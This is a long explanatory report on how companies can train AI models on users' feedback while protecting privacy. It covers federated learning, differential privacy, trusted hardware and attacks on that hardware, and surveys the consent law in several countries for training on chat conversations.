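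Private training could let a company delete conversations sooner, since they are no longer needed once the model is trained. But the company will often want to reuse them for the next model, and each new run adds to the privacy loss. If it kept a rated conversation for five years and trained on it every month at ε = 1, adding up the runs would give an upper bound of ε = 60 on the total privacy loss. Deleting the conversation after the first run would keep the bound at 1 and remove the text from storage, but the company would then need new feedback for every model.

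## Can a company learn from conversations without collecting them?

A company can learn from text that it never reads. Google trains the language models in its phone keyboard this way, and Apple uses a different method to learn what people's emails are like. Both companies designed their methods for text on users' devices. A hosted assistant is a harder case because the conversation reaches the company's servers before the user has rated anything. The best candidate for hosted assistants is server hardware meant to stop even its owner from reading the data it processes, but researchers keep finding ways to break it.

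### Phones that train a shared model

In federated learning, users' devices do the training. Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, uses it to train small models that suggest the next word and correct typing errors. The server sends the current model to several thousand phones that are charging and on Wi-Fi. Each phone trains its copy briefly on what its owner has typed, then sends back only the changes to the model's weights. The server averages the changes, updates the shared model and starts another round with other phones.

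The changes each phone sends can still reveal what its owner typed. Gboard's models store a row of numbers for each word in their vocabulary, and training on a sentence changes those rows only for the words it contains. Anyone who saw one phone's changes could therefore work out many of the words. Secure aggregation prevents this by having each phone add random numbers to its changes before sending them. These random numbers cancel out when the changes from all the phones are added together.

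Suppose three phones want to send 4, 7 and 2. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one adds and the other subtracts, and all results wrap around at 100. If the secret numbers are 61 for the first and second phones, 18 for the first and third, and 35 for the second and third, the phones send:

- 4 + 61 + 18 = 83
- 7 − 61 + 35 = −19, which wraps around to 81
- 2 − 18 − 35 = −51, which wraps around to 49

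Each number looks random to the server, but the total is 213, which wraps around to 13, the sum of 4, 7 and 2. If a phone drops out, its masks no longer cancel, and the remaining phones have to help the server repair the total. Gascón and Raykova (2026) write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that the method's use has been limited because phones must stay online through several rounds of messages.

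An exact total can also reveal one phone's changes. A company that faked 6,499 of the 6,500 phones in a round could subtract the fake phones' changes from the total and recover the real phone's. Gboard therefore also uses differential privacy. Each phone limits the overall size of its changes, and the server adds noise to the total. This resembles DP-SGD, but the usual privacy accounting for DP-SGD assumes random batches, and Google has to take whichever phones are charging. It therefore uses DP-FTRL, whose guarantee depends on how many rounds a phone joins and how far apart they are. A timer on each phone keeps it from taking part again for several days.

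Users still have to trust Google's server. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assume that the server follows the procedure, even if it inspects the data it receives. The server has the exact total before it adds the noise, and users cannot check that it adds any. Only two of the more than twenty models in the paper used secure aggregation, which was notably slower. For the others, the server received each phone's changes unmasked. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), also at Google, acknowledge that basic federated systems offer limited protection against a malicious provider.

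### What Gboard gained, and how many phones it took

Google states many of Gboard's guarantees as a number ρ, from a variant of differential privacy that is convenient for adding up many rounds. It converts to the usual budget by

ε ≤ ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

Gboard uses a δ of one in 10 billion, so a ρ of 0.48 means an ε of at most about 7.1. (More careful conversions give slightly lower values.) Xu and colleagues tested the private models on real users against the models that Gboard had used before:

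| Language and country | Earlier model | Change in suggestions picked | Change in accuracy | Estimated phones | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, Germany | Word counts | +8.3% | +12.5% | 3.2 million | 0.48 |
| English, UK | Word counts | +3.3% | +7.7% | 2.4 million | 0.48 |
| Portuguese, Portugal | Word counts | +4.0% | +7.8% | 0.8 million | 1.86 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | Neural network without noise | +0.2% | +0.3% | 16.6 million | 0.45 |
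| English, US | Neural network without noise | −0.4% | +0.1% | 13 million | 1.31 |

The large gains in the first three rows come mostly from replacing simple word counts with neural networks. The last two rows are better evidence of how much privacy protection reduces performance, and they show almost no reduction. But these models have only 2.4 to 6.4 million weights and a narrow task. Performance fell far more for VaultGemma, which has a billion weights and was trained on text from across the web.

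Portugal has the weakest guarantee in the table because it has the fewest phones. Training took 530 rounds with 6,500 phones in each. Portugal had about 830,000 phones, so each took part in about four rounds on average, and some could have taken part in eight.

*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that Gboard had more than 30 such models by February 2024, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. Each guarantee covers everything that one device contributes to one model. One of the strongest guarantees was for a model for Brazil, whose training used more than 12,000 phones in each of 2,000 rounds and let no phone join more than twice. That requires at least 12 million phones, more than most companies could recruit.

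### Preferences and large models

A phone could train a reward model the same way, keeping the conversation and rating and sending only masked changes. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024) is an early proposal of this kind.

 

However, averaging can erase people's preferences when they conflict. If half the users like short answers and half like long ones, their changes push the shared model in opposite directions and cancel out. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) found that when the groups were evenly balanced, a single federated reward model did no better than guessing. After a few steps of further training on each user's own data, it outperformed reward models trained on everyone's data in one place. The shared model had evidently learned something useful, but each user needs a personal version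 of it.

Model size is the other obstacle. At four bytes per number, each phone would have to send about 26 megabytes of changes per round for the largest Gboard model in the table's family, and four gigabytes for a model with a billion weights. Training also needs much more memory than running a model. Apple (2026) lists work on both problems from its workshop on private machine learning, including a way to fine-tune language models within a phone's memory and a federated method that trains only small add-on matrices. These could make medium-sized models practical, but a leading assistant is far too big for a phone.

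Google met this limit with Gboard's proofreading feature, which uses a large language model. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, write that training such models on phones strains current federated systems. Google instead prompts a large model to generate typing data, for example by asking it to imagine messaging family on a phone. Gemini then adds common errors to the generated sentences, producing pairs of wrong and corrected text. Small models trained privately on phones help identify which examples resemble real typing, and Google gives those more weight when training the proofreader.

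Invented text has also helped Gboard's small models. Before any training on users' data, models first trained on invented text had 22.8% higher next-word accuracy, in relative terms, than models first trained on web pages. After training on users' data, the advantage was slight, and Xu and Zhang still consider that data critical.

### Invented emails that devices vote on

Apple also uses invented text, but has users' devices select the realistic examples. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how the company uses this method to improve email summaries without collecting anyone's email. A language model first writes a large set of messages on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis the next day at 11:30. Apple turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as the message's topic, language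 and length. It then sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics.

Each device computes embeddings for a few of its owner's recent emails and finds the invented message closest to them. It adds noise to its choice before reporting it, and Apple counts the votes. If the tennis message gets many votes, Apple can write similar ones about football or another sport and hold another vote. The winning messages can then serve as training or test data.

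Apple gives no ε for these votes, so the settings in this example are invented. Suppose a million devices choose among 1,000 messages and report by randomized response at ε = 4. Only about 5% of reports would be true, and a message that nobody chose would still get around 950 votes, give or take 31. A message that was closest for 1% of devices would get about 1,460 votes and stand out clearly, but one that was closest for 0.1% would get about 1,000, which is hard to tell from chance.

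Apple uses a more direct method for short prompts, such as those for Genmoji, the custom emoji that people create by describing them (for example, "dinosaur in a cowboy hat"). It asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a particular fragment of a prompt, and some devices answer at random. Apple sets the noise so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. It doesn't publish ε for this method either, so outsiders can't compare the protection with that of Apple's earlier telemetry.

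In both methods, only a noisy choice or answer leaves the device. Users have to trust Apple's software to add the noise and limit how often it requests an answer. Apple says it receives the answers without an IP address or any identifier linked to an account.

The email method fails when Apple's model hasn't generated a message similar to users' mail. Each device always votes for the closest message available, however poor the match, and Apple learns only which message won, not how well it matched. The votes can help Apple learn what people write about, but not whether a summary was good. Apple's account doesn't include a measurement of how much the method improved its summaries.

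Apple planned in 2025 to extend the polling to image tools, writing tools and other features. Its September 2026 privacy notice says that, for people who share analytics, it may collect trends in the content processed by Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. The notice also describes using common phrases to prepare images in advance, which a phone can fetch without revealing which one it is fetching. The notice does not describe a new version of the email method. In June 2026 Apple repeated that it does not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions. That is a fair description of the emails themselves, but the votes can still influence the invented text that Apple trains on.

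### Servers meant to keep out their owner

The third approach sends the text to a server, but in a form that only approved programs can read. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory and stops the machine's operator from reading the data or changing the program. The processor can also sign a record of exactly which program it is running, so a phone can check the program before sending anything.

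*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google does this. A phone gets an encryption key from a key server that runs in a TEE. The phone checks that the key server's code and a list of permitted programs both appear in a public log, then encrypts its data and uploads it with the list attached. The key server gives the decryption key only to a TEE running a program on that list. It also tracks how often each upload has contributed to a result, and erases the key after a set time. Anyone can compile the published code and check that it matches the log, but outsiders can't verify the erasure.

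Google first used such a system in Gboard. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes using secure hardware to discover new words. Meta has a similar system, and *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) explains how phones compare the running program with published code before they send data.

Google's Recorder app comes closest to what an assistant would need. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains that some users' encrypted transcripts go to a TEE, where a language model with 4 billion weights sorts them by topic. Google receives only noisy totals (ε = 1). The model could also answer questions such as "is the user frustrated?" or grade the app's summaries. Developers can change the question freely because the noise protects people even from a question designed to single someone out.

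The two accounts of this system disagree on what its privacy guarantee covers. Lagzdin and Ramage say it covers each user, while Cheu and colleagues say it covers each upload. If Cheu and colleagues are right, people who upload many transcripts get weaker protection.

Even the settings of such a system can reveal private information. Cheu and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants to know whether Alice's data falls into one group or two. The system uses the 83rd percentile of the number of groups per person to decide how much noise to add. The attacker adds 82 fake people with one group and 17 with two, which makes 100 people including Alice. The 83rd-lowest number is then 1 if Alice has one group and 2 if she has two, so the percentile reveals which is true. Google therefore also adds noise when it calculates the percentile.

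In September 2026 Google reported using the same hardware to train Gboard's models. Phones now upload their encrypted training data once, and all the training happens on the servers. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, compare this with the older system:

| | Training on phones | Training in TEEs |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model: phones that contributed | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
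| Japanese model: time to gather contributions | 38 days | About 6 days |
| English model: most turns for any phone in 5,000 rounds | 8 | 3 |
| English model: fewest rounds between a phone's turns | 561 | 1,822 |
| English model: noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The improvement comes from spreading contributions evenly across phones. The English model needed 5,000 rounds of 6,500 contributions, or 32.5 million in total. With 11.8 million uploads already on the server, no phone needs to contribute more than three times. On the older system, phones that were often charging took part more than others, and the noise had to be large enough to protect the phones that took part most.

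In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed about as well with the new English model as with the old one. Training took three weeks instead of two months, and ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215. Google calls this a privacy budget three times smaller, but ε falls by less than half, from about 8.3 to 4.7. The largest model Google has trained this way has 10 million weights. Daly and colleagues expect much larger ones to need graphics processors inside the protected environment.

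### Attacks on the hardware

A TEE replaces trust in the company with trust in the chip. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip's maker does not collude with the company, and they do not claim protection against side channels, which are clues such as a program's timing or the pattern of its memory use. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, note that the threat models for most deployments exclude side channels. Their attack on Intel's version of a TEE can recover parts of users' prompts. Before a language model reads a prompt, a program looks up each piece of text in a table, and a server operator who can see which parts of memory the program uses can infer the words.

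Other attacks break the protection more directly. In the TEE.fail attack, reported by SecurityWeek, researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. Some of these keys sign the record of which program is running, so an attacker could use them to make an unprotected machine look genuine. The attack requires physical access, which a remote hacker is unlikely to have, but the company that owns the data centre has physical access to every machine in it.

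In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed an attack that needs no physical access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, it lets a malicious operator read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge the signed record. Google's Recorder system relies on this type of AMD protection. Both attacks undermine the promise that Google could not look at users' data even if it tried, though neither shows that anyone has stolen that data from Google.

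One response is to add protection that does not depend on the chip. For Android's SafetyCore, which helps detect unwanted content on phones, Gascón and Raykova combine TEEs with a new form of secure aggregation that needs only one message from each phone. The server never decrypts any phone's individual contribution, so breaking the chip would not expose it. This works for adding up numbers, but the server cannot run a language model on text it can't decrypt.

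Apple uses several layers of protection in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that answer requests too demanding for its devices. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that when the company extended the system to Google's data centres in 2026, it added a permanent record of every machine and required checks rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple also publishes the software for inspection. An outside study, *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), confirmed that the system's responses do not depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with Apple's promise to store nothing, but testing responses cannot rule out a hidden copy of the requests.

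### Which design suits a hosted assistant?

Federated learning is a poor fit for assistants that run on a company's servers. The user's device would have to run and train a reward model on a conversation that the company has already received. This wouldn't improve privacy unless the company also deleted its own copy, and users would have to trust that it had. The method makes more sense for assistants that run entirely on a phone or laptop.

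Apple's voting method would be much easier to add. When a user gives a thumbs-down, the app could compare the conversation with a list of invented failures and send a noisy vote for the closest match. The company would learn which common problems to work on, and could pay annotators to write better answers to invented examples. It would still miss any failure it had not imagined, and would also have to delete the original conversation.

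TEEs are the best fit because they can process the full conversation and the rating together. The app already has the conversation on the user's screen, so it could encrypt it along with the rating and permit only one use, such as training a reward model with noise. For the strongest protection, the assistant would also have to answer inside a TEE, as Apple's does, so that no ordinary server held the text. The Decoder's *Google introduces Private AI Compute to protect user data during AI inference* describes a similar Google service for running Gemini models, so the approach is possible with large models.

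Training is further behind. Reward models often have billions of weights, and Google's limit so far is 10 million. But a reward model like Cho and Sun's would stay far below that limit, because it trains only a small final layer on top of a fixed language model. Recorder already runs a 4-billion-weight model in a TEE, so this kind of reward model looks feasible with current systems, although Cho and Sun's was not very accurate.

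The company would also be unable to read the conversations when something went wrong. Han and colleagues could trace their model's constant farewells to the word "bye" in messages with hearts. With TEEs, engineers would first have to suspect such a pattern, then request a noisy count of it. "Bye" is common enough to show up in such a count, but a rarer fault might go unnoticed until the new model reached users.

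## When does the law require consent to train on feedback?

In the EU, the UK, Brazil and the United States, a company can usually train on users' conversations without asking them first, provided it is open about doing so and, outside the United States, lets them object. Canada and China require consent, with exceptions. Almost everywhere, the rules are stricter when a conversation contains health details or the user is a child. None of these places has a special rule for ratings, and none of the main cases settled whether a thumbs-up permits training on the conversation around it. Where the law requires specific consent, a thumbs-up probably isn't enough, particularly if the user had already opted out.

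### Consent and legitimate interests in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to have a legal basis for every use of personal data. One basis is consent, where the user agrees beforehand. Another is legitimate interests, which lets a company use the data without asking if it has a good reason and the user's interests don't outweigh it, though the user can then object. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives legitimate interests as the company's basis for using personal information in training data.

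Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the user must express it through a statement or a clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. The company must be able to prove that it got consent, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

National regulators in the EU coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) explains that no legal basis ranks above another, and sets out three steps for a company that wants to rely on legitimate interests in AI:

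1. Identify the interest that the company is pursuing.
2. Check that using the data is necessary for it.
3. Check that people's interests and fundamental rights don't override it.

A company that trains on feedback can easily pass the first step, since making an assistant more useful is a real and lawful aim. Necessity is harder to show, because the company has to consider whether something less intrusive would work. Comparing two versions of a model requires only counts of ratings, so a company that kept whole conversations for this purpose would probably fail the necessity test. Training a reward model does require text, but a regulator could still ask why the company needed names, stored the text for five years, or used ordinary training when private training would have produced nearly the same model.

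The third step depends a lot on what users reasonably expect, as the law firm CMS also notes in its summary, *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. CMS adds that legitimate interests can't be the default basis for AI training. Safeguards help the company's case, and those the EDPB suggests include an unconditional opt-out that people can use before training begins.

In a 2023 case about Meta's collection of data across its services and other websites, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this interest could outweigh users' rights, given how much data Meta was collecting and how little users expected it. That doubt doesn't fully apply to training on conversations that people knowingly had with an assistant, because this is less surprising than tracking them across the web. However, the conversations may be much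 more intimate than the data Meta collected.

### Health, religion and other sensitive subjects

Legitimate interests alone aren't enough for a company to train on what the GDPR calls special categories of data, which include data about health, religion, political opinions and sex life. The company also needs one of a short list of exceptions, and for private chats the obvious one is explicit consent. Another exception covers facts that people have plainly made public themselves, which may help a company that trains on social media posts but not one that trains on private conversations.

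In the same 2023 case, the court held that when a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the sensitive parts, the ban applies to the whole set if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. Any large collection of chats will almost certainly contain such an item. If one conversation in a hundred mentions the user's health, the chance that 1,000 conversations contain no health data is about 1 in 23,000.

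Read literally, this rule would make it very hard to train on users' chats in the EU without explicit consent. Companies rely on filters to remove sensitive details before training, but the filters themselves have to process those details and will miss some. European regulators haven't enforced the literal reading against AI developers, and the EU is considering changing the rule.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

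The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law, in November 2025. One new article would state that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, at first resisted. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported on an April 2026 draft that rejected the article. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position that restored it as Article 88bis.

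This isn't law yet. The European Parliament has to settle its position before it can negotiate with the Council, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in early October.

There is a real disagreement about what Article 88bis would do. The privacy group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, calls it "digital expropriation". noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that it would make AI companies' interests prevail automatically over users' rights, and that the safeguards the Council added already apply to all data processing anyway. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from a German technology site, takes the text to preserve the balancing test, because the article refers to the existing provision on legitimate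 interests and the test is part of that provision. KIberblick's interpretation seems closer to the wording. But noyb is probably right that the article would shift the balance in practice, since a regulator would find it harder to argue that AI training is an illegitimate aim. (noyb also wrote that Germany supported the text, whereas Rudl reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia.)

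KIberblick describes a narrow new exception for sensitive data, which would allow such data in training material only if the company had not set out to collect it. A company that found sensitive data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* also lists sensitive data in AI training among the Council's changes.

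Rated conversations might not qualify. A company that collects them from millions of people knows that many will mention illnesses, even if it would prefer that they didn't. The company would have a better argument if it filtered the text first than if it selected medical conversations to improve medical answers.

The Council's text would keep the right to object. So even if the Omnibus passes in this form, it won't settle what happens when someone opts out of training and then rates an answer.

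### Reading data from the user's device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law, requires a company to get consent before it stores or reads information on a person's phone or computer, unless this is necessary to transmit a message or provide a service the user explicitly asked for. This is the rule behind cookie banners. It also applies to information that isn't personal, and a company can't rely on legitimate interests instead of consent.

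A thumbs-up is fairly safe under this rule, because the user is asking the app to send it. An assistant's website would probably need consent to record implicit signals, such as mouse movements or how long an answer stays on the screen, because it would be collecting information from the device that it doesn't need in order to answer. A coding tool can read a programmer's files to carry out a task, but returning later only to check whether the programmer kept its edits is harder to defend as part of the service.

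Training on a conversation that is already on the company's servers doesn't involve the user's device again, so only the GDPR applies to that training.

The Commission wanted to move the cookie rule into the GDPR and make websites respect a choice that people set once in their browsers. The Council rejected that. According to KIberblick, its version keeps Article 5(3) but adds exemptions, including one for measuring a service's own audience with anonymous totals. That exemption might let a company count how often people retry an answer, but it would not cover training because it allows no other purpose. Where consent is still necessary, users could refuse with one click, and a company could not ask again for the same purpose for at least four months. National governments would have two years to write these rules into law.

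### Italy's fine and Meta's restart

Europe has produced much more guidance on AI training than enforcement. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took the strongest action. It temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 after a data breach and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It found, among other failings, that OpenAI had not shown that it chose a legal basis for training before it began processing personal data. It also criticized the privacy policy and the lack of age checks.

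OpenAI said it released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a research preview to gather feedback from a diverse group of users, according to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court in Rome that heard the company's appeal. OpenAI therefore planned to collect feedback from launch, but according to the Garante, it had not yet established by then that it could legally train on personal data.

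The court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 because the wrong regulator had imposed it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for cross-border activities. Ireland's regulator had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete by then, and that only continuing ones had to go to Ireland. The court ruled that the Garante should have handed over the whole case, because it had not yet made a final decision when OpenAI established its Irish base.

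PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* notes that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) argues that the practical result is as bad for the Garante as losing on the substance. That may be true for this fine, but the judgment gives other companies no reason to think that OpenAI's conduct was lawful.

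The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the annulled fine the only final GDPR decision adopted about the period when generative AI first reached the public. It also points out that pressure short of a fine has worked. Within weeks of the 2023 ban, OpenAI added a privacy notice and, partly because of the ban, a way to opt out of training, which a rating can now override.

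In June 2024, after talks with the Irish regulator, Meta paused a plan to train on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. It restarted in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier objection form and measures to remove identifying details. It also said it would train on people's questions to Meta AI. A German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused in a preliminary ruling. It accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests rather than consent, partly because Meta had announced the plan and let people object. The dispute was about public posts, so the ruling is weak support for training on private chats, where people have more reason to expect confidentiality.

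X gave in sooner, agreeing to stop using the posts at issue after Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court in August 2024 over the use of Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. The Commission's *Annual Report 2025* lists a new inquiry into X's use of European users' data to train generative AI, so the Commission may yet rule on the legal basis.

### Canada looked at the chats themselves

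The most useful findings on conversations with an assistant come from Canada. In May 2026, the federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta finished a joint investigation of how OpenAI trained GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) treats users' chats separately from text OpenAI collected from the web.

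The regulators accepted that training on chats was an appropriate purpose and that it was effective. They also accepted that the remaining risk was proportionate to the benefit, since OpenAI had separated the chats from user accounts and filtered them. OpenAI argued that people had implicitly consented by using the service. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators held that it should have obtained express consent, because the filter could still miss sensitive details and because most users at the time would not have expected their chats to be used for training, possibly with people reading them.

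Quebec's regulator focused on the settings, which the province's law requires to be the most private by default. Training on chats should therefore have been off until the user turned it on. The regulator also found that OpenAI had told account holders enough about training, but not people who used the free website without an account.

OpenAI mostly disagreed with the findings but promised several changes, including telling signed-out users, before their first prompt, that it may review their chats and train on them. The federal commissioner then considered the complaint conditionally resolved, in part because OpenAI had improved its filter and the public now knows more about how companies train AI.

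That second reason is uncomfortable, since it means a practice can become lawful partly because companies have done it long enough for people to expect it. British Columbia and Alberta rejected this reasoning for text from the web. According to the full report, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), their laws list the conditions for consent that a person doesn't state outright, and changing expectations aren't among them. Quebec's regulator also left its complaint about consent unresolved. The federal commissioner can only make recommendations, but the provincial regulators can issue orders, so they can enforce the stricter view.

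### The United States mostly polices promises

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so what a company has told its users matters more than whether it asked for their consent. Training on chats after promising not to exposes a company to FTC action, which it usually wouldn't face if it had never made the promise.

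In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that they may be acting unfairly or deceptively if they start using people's data for AI training and tell them only through a surreptitious, retroactive amendment to their terms or privacy policy. The warning is guidance, not a new rule, but it follows older cases. In 2004 the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, for renting out customers' information after promising not to, and for applying a revised policy to data it already had.

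The FTC can also seek to have a model deleted. In 2021 it accused the photo app Everalbum of using people's photos for facial recognition without proper permission and of keeping photos from closed accounts. The settlement required the company to delete the photos and the algorithms it had developed with them. Deletion is a much greater threat to an AI developer than a small fine, although the FTC has never used it against a leading language model.

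The California Consumer Privacy Act goes further. A business has to tell people, at or before collection, which kinds of personal information it collects, why, and how long it keeps each kind. It needs consent to use the information for anything other than what people would reasonably expect or a compatible purpose. People can also ask it to delete what it collected from them. But the right to opt out covers selling data and sharing it for advertising. A company that trains its own model on its own users' chats isn't necessarily doing either, so the opt-out switches that AI companies offer Californians are largely voluntary.

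Section 3111 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information and when they collected it. The law doesn't give people a right to refuse training on their data. OpenAI's one-page *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information from users among the sources and says that users can opt out of training on their content. It doesn't mention ratings, or that rating a conversation can bring it back into training after an opt-out, so a Californian who read only the summary would be misled about what opting out does.

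### China, South Korea, Brazil and the UK

China's Personal Information Protection Law has no equivalent of legitimate interests as a legal basis. A company that wants to train on identifiable chats will usually need consent, since training goes beyond what is necessary to answer the user. China's 2023 rules for generative AI repeat the consent requirement for training data. They also forbid providers from collecting personal information they don't need or illegally keeping inputs that can identify a user. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee adds that users should be able to turn off training on their inputs, in no more than four clicks from the main screen if the control is a menu option.

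In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and form emotional bonds with users. The draft barred providers from training on users' interactions without separate consent, meaning consent to that use alone rather than to a long list of terms. Strict rules are sensible here because positive ratings at Meta were most common in this kind of conversation.

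The case closest to training on chatbot feedback comes from South Korea. Scatter Lab collected private messages through apps that analysed people's relationships, then used the messages to develop a chatbot called Lee Luda. The apps' privacy policy mentioned "new service development", and the company treated logging in as agreement. In 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission fined the company about 103 million won (around $90,000), finding that users could not have expected this use and had not properly consented. The same reasoning is a problem for any company that relies on a phrase like "improving our services" to cover AI training. South Korean law also allows companies to use personal data without consent for legitimate interests, but only where the company's interest clearly outweighs the individual's.

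Brazil's law resembles the GDPR. In July 2024 its regulator ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' posts, under threat of a daily fine, because Meta had given poor notice, made it hard to object and used children's data. The regulator lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify people by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form and, for the time being, exclude under-18s' data.

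The UK kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU. Meta resumed training on British adults' public posts in September 2024 with a simpler objection form, and the UK regulator said it had not approved the plan but would monitor it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 departs from EU rules by allowing a service to read information from a device without consent to measure how people use the service and improve it, as long as it explains this clearly and offers an easy way to object. This exception may help companies that want only statistics, such as counts of ratings, but it is less suited to collecting conversations.

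| | Can a company train on ordinary chats without express consent? | What must users know? | Sensitive data and children | Can users change their minds? | What if the terms change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, if it passes the three-step test | Purpose, legal basis and right to object | Explicit consent or another narrow exception; where a child's consent is the basis, parents decide below an age of 13 to 16, depending on the country | Yes, by withdrawing consent or objecting | Notice before a new use, which must be compatible or have its own consent |
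| UK | Yes, under much the same test | As in the EU | As in the EU, with an age limit of 13 | As in the EU | As in the EU |
| US, federal | Usually | No general duty, but the company must not mislead | Parents' consent for online services to collect data from under-13s | No general right | The FTC may act against quiet, retroactive changes |
| California | Usually, if people would expect it | Types of data, purposes and storage time; a summary of training data | A limited right to restrict uses of sensitive data | They can request deletion, with exceptions | New notice, and consent for an unexpected purpose |
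| Canada, federal | Only if the data are not sensitive and users expect it | Purpose, in terms they can understand | Express consent, generally | Yes, with some legal limits | New consent for a new purpose |
| China | Usually not | Purpose, method, types of data and storage time | Separate consent; parents decide for under-14s | Yes, by withdrawing consent | New consent |
| South Korea | Sometimes, if its interest clearly outweighs theirs | Purpose, types of data and storage time | Separate consent; parents decide for under-14s | Yes, they can ask it to stop | New consent, unless the new use is closely related |
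| Brazil | Yes, if users' rights don't outweigh its interest | Purpose, and how the company uses the data | Specific consent or a narrow exception; a child's best interests come first | Yes, by withdrawing consent or objecting to unlawful use | Notice, and a chance to withdraw consent |

### Changing one's mind after the training run

The right to withdraw consent is most useful before the company has trained on the conversation. Under the GDPR, withdrawal stops future use but doesn't make earlier training unlawful. The person can also ask the company to erase the stored record, but it is hard to remove one conversation's influence from a model's weights. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that this isn't currently feasible, and that it instead blocks a person's details from appearing in ChatGPT's answers and filters them out of future training.

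Blocking works tolerably for a name or a phone number, but it makes little sense for a rated conversation, which may only have given the model a slight preference for shorter answers about medicines. In that case, the person has probably lost very little and would most want the company to delete the text.

Training on feedback soon after collecting it makes consent harder to withdraw. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable time between collecting data and training on them, so that people can object. Cursor updates its coding agent from users' reactions as often as every five hours, so by the time a programmer has second thoughts the next morning, the agent could already have been updated several times. Removing the link between feedback and the user's account also makes withdrawal harder.

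If training was unlawful from the start, for example because users' consent was invalid, the EDPB's opinion allows regulators to order the developer to erase the dataset or even the model, rather than just a few conversations.

A company that changes its terms can avoid legal trouble more simply by applying the new terms only to new conversations. Anthropic did roughly this in 2025 when it began to train on consumers' chats. It asked existing users to choose whether to allow training, and did not train on old conversations unless the user resumed them. To reuse older feedback in the EU, a company has to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, how sensitive the data are and how the change could affect people. If it originally relied on consent for a different purpose, it has to ask for consent again.

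### Does a thumbs-up count as consent?

Someone who has turned off training might ask an assistant about the side effects of an antidepressant, then ask for a dinner recipe in the same chat and click thumbs-down because the recipe contains nuts. Under OpenAI's rule, the company may train on the whole conversation, including the part about the antidepressant.

There is a decent argument that clicking to rate an answer counts as consent. Rating is voluntary and deliberate, most people would guess that feedback helps improve the product, and OpenAI explains on its help page what happens to the conversation. A user who objects to training in general might well still want the company to learn from one bad answer.

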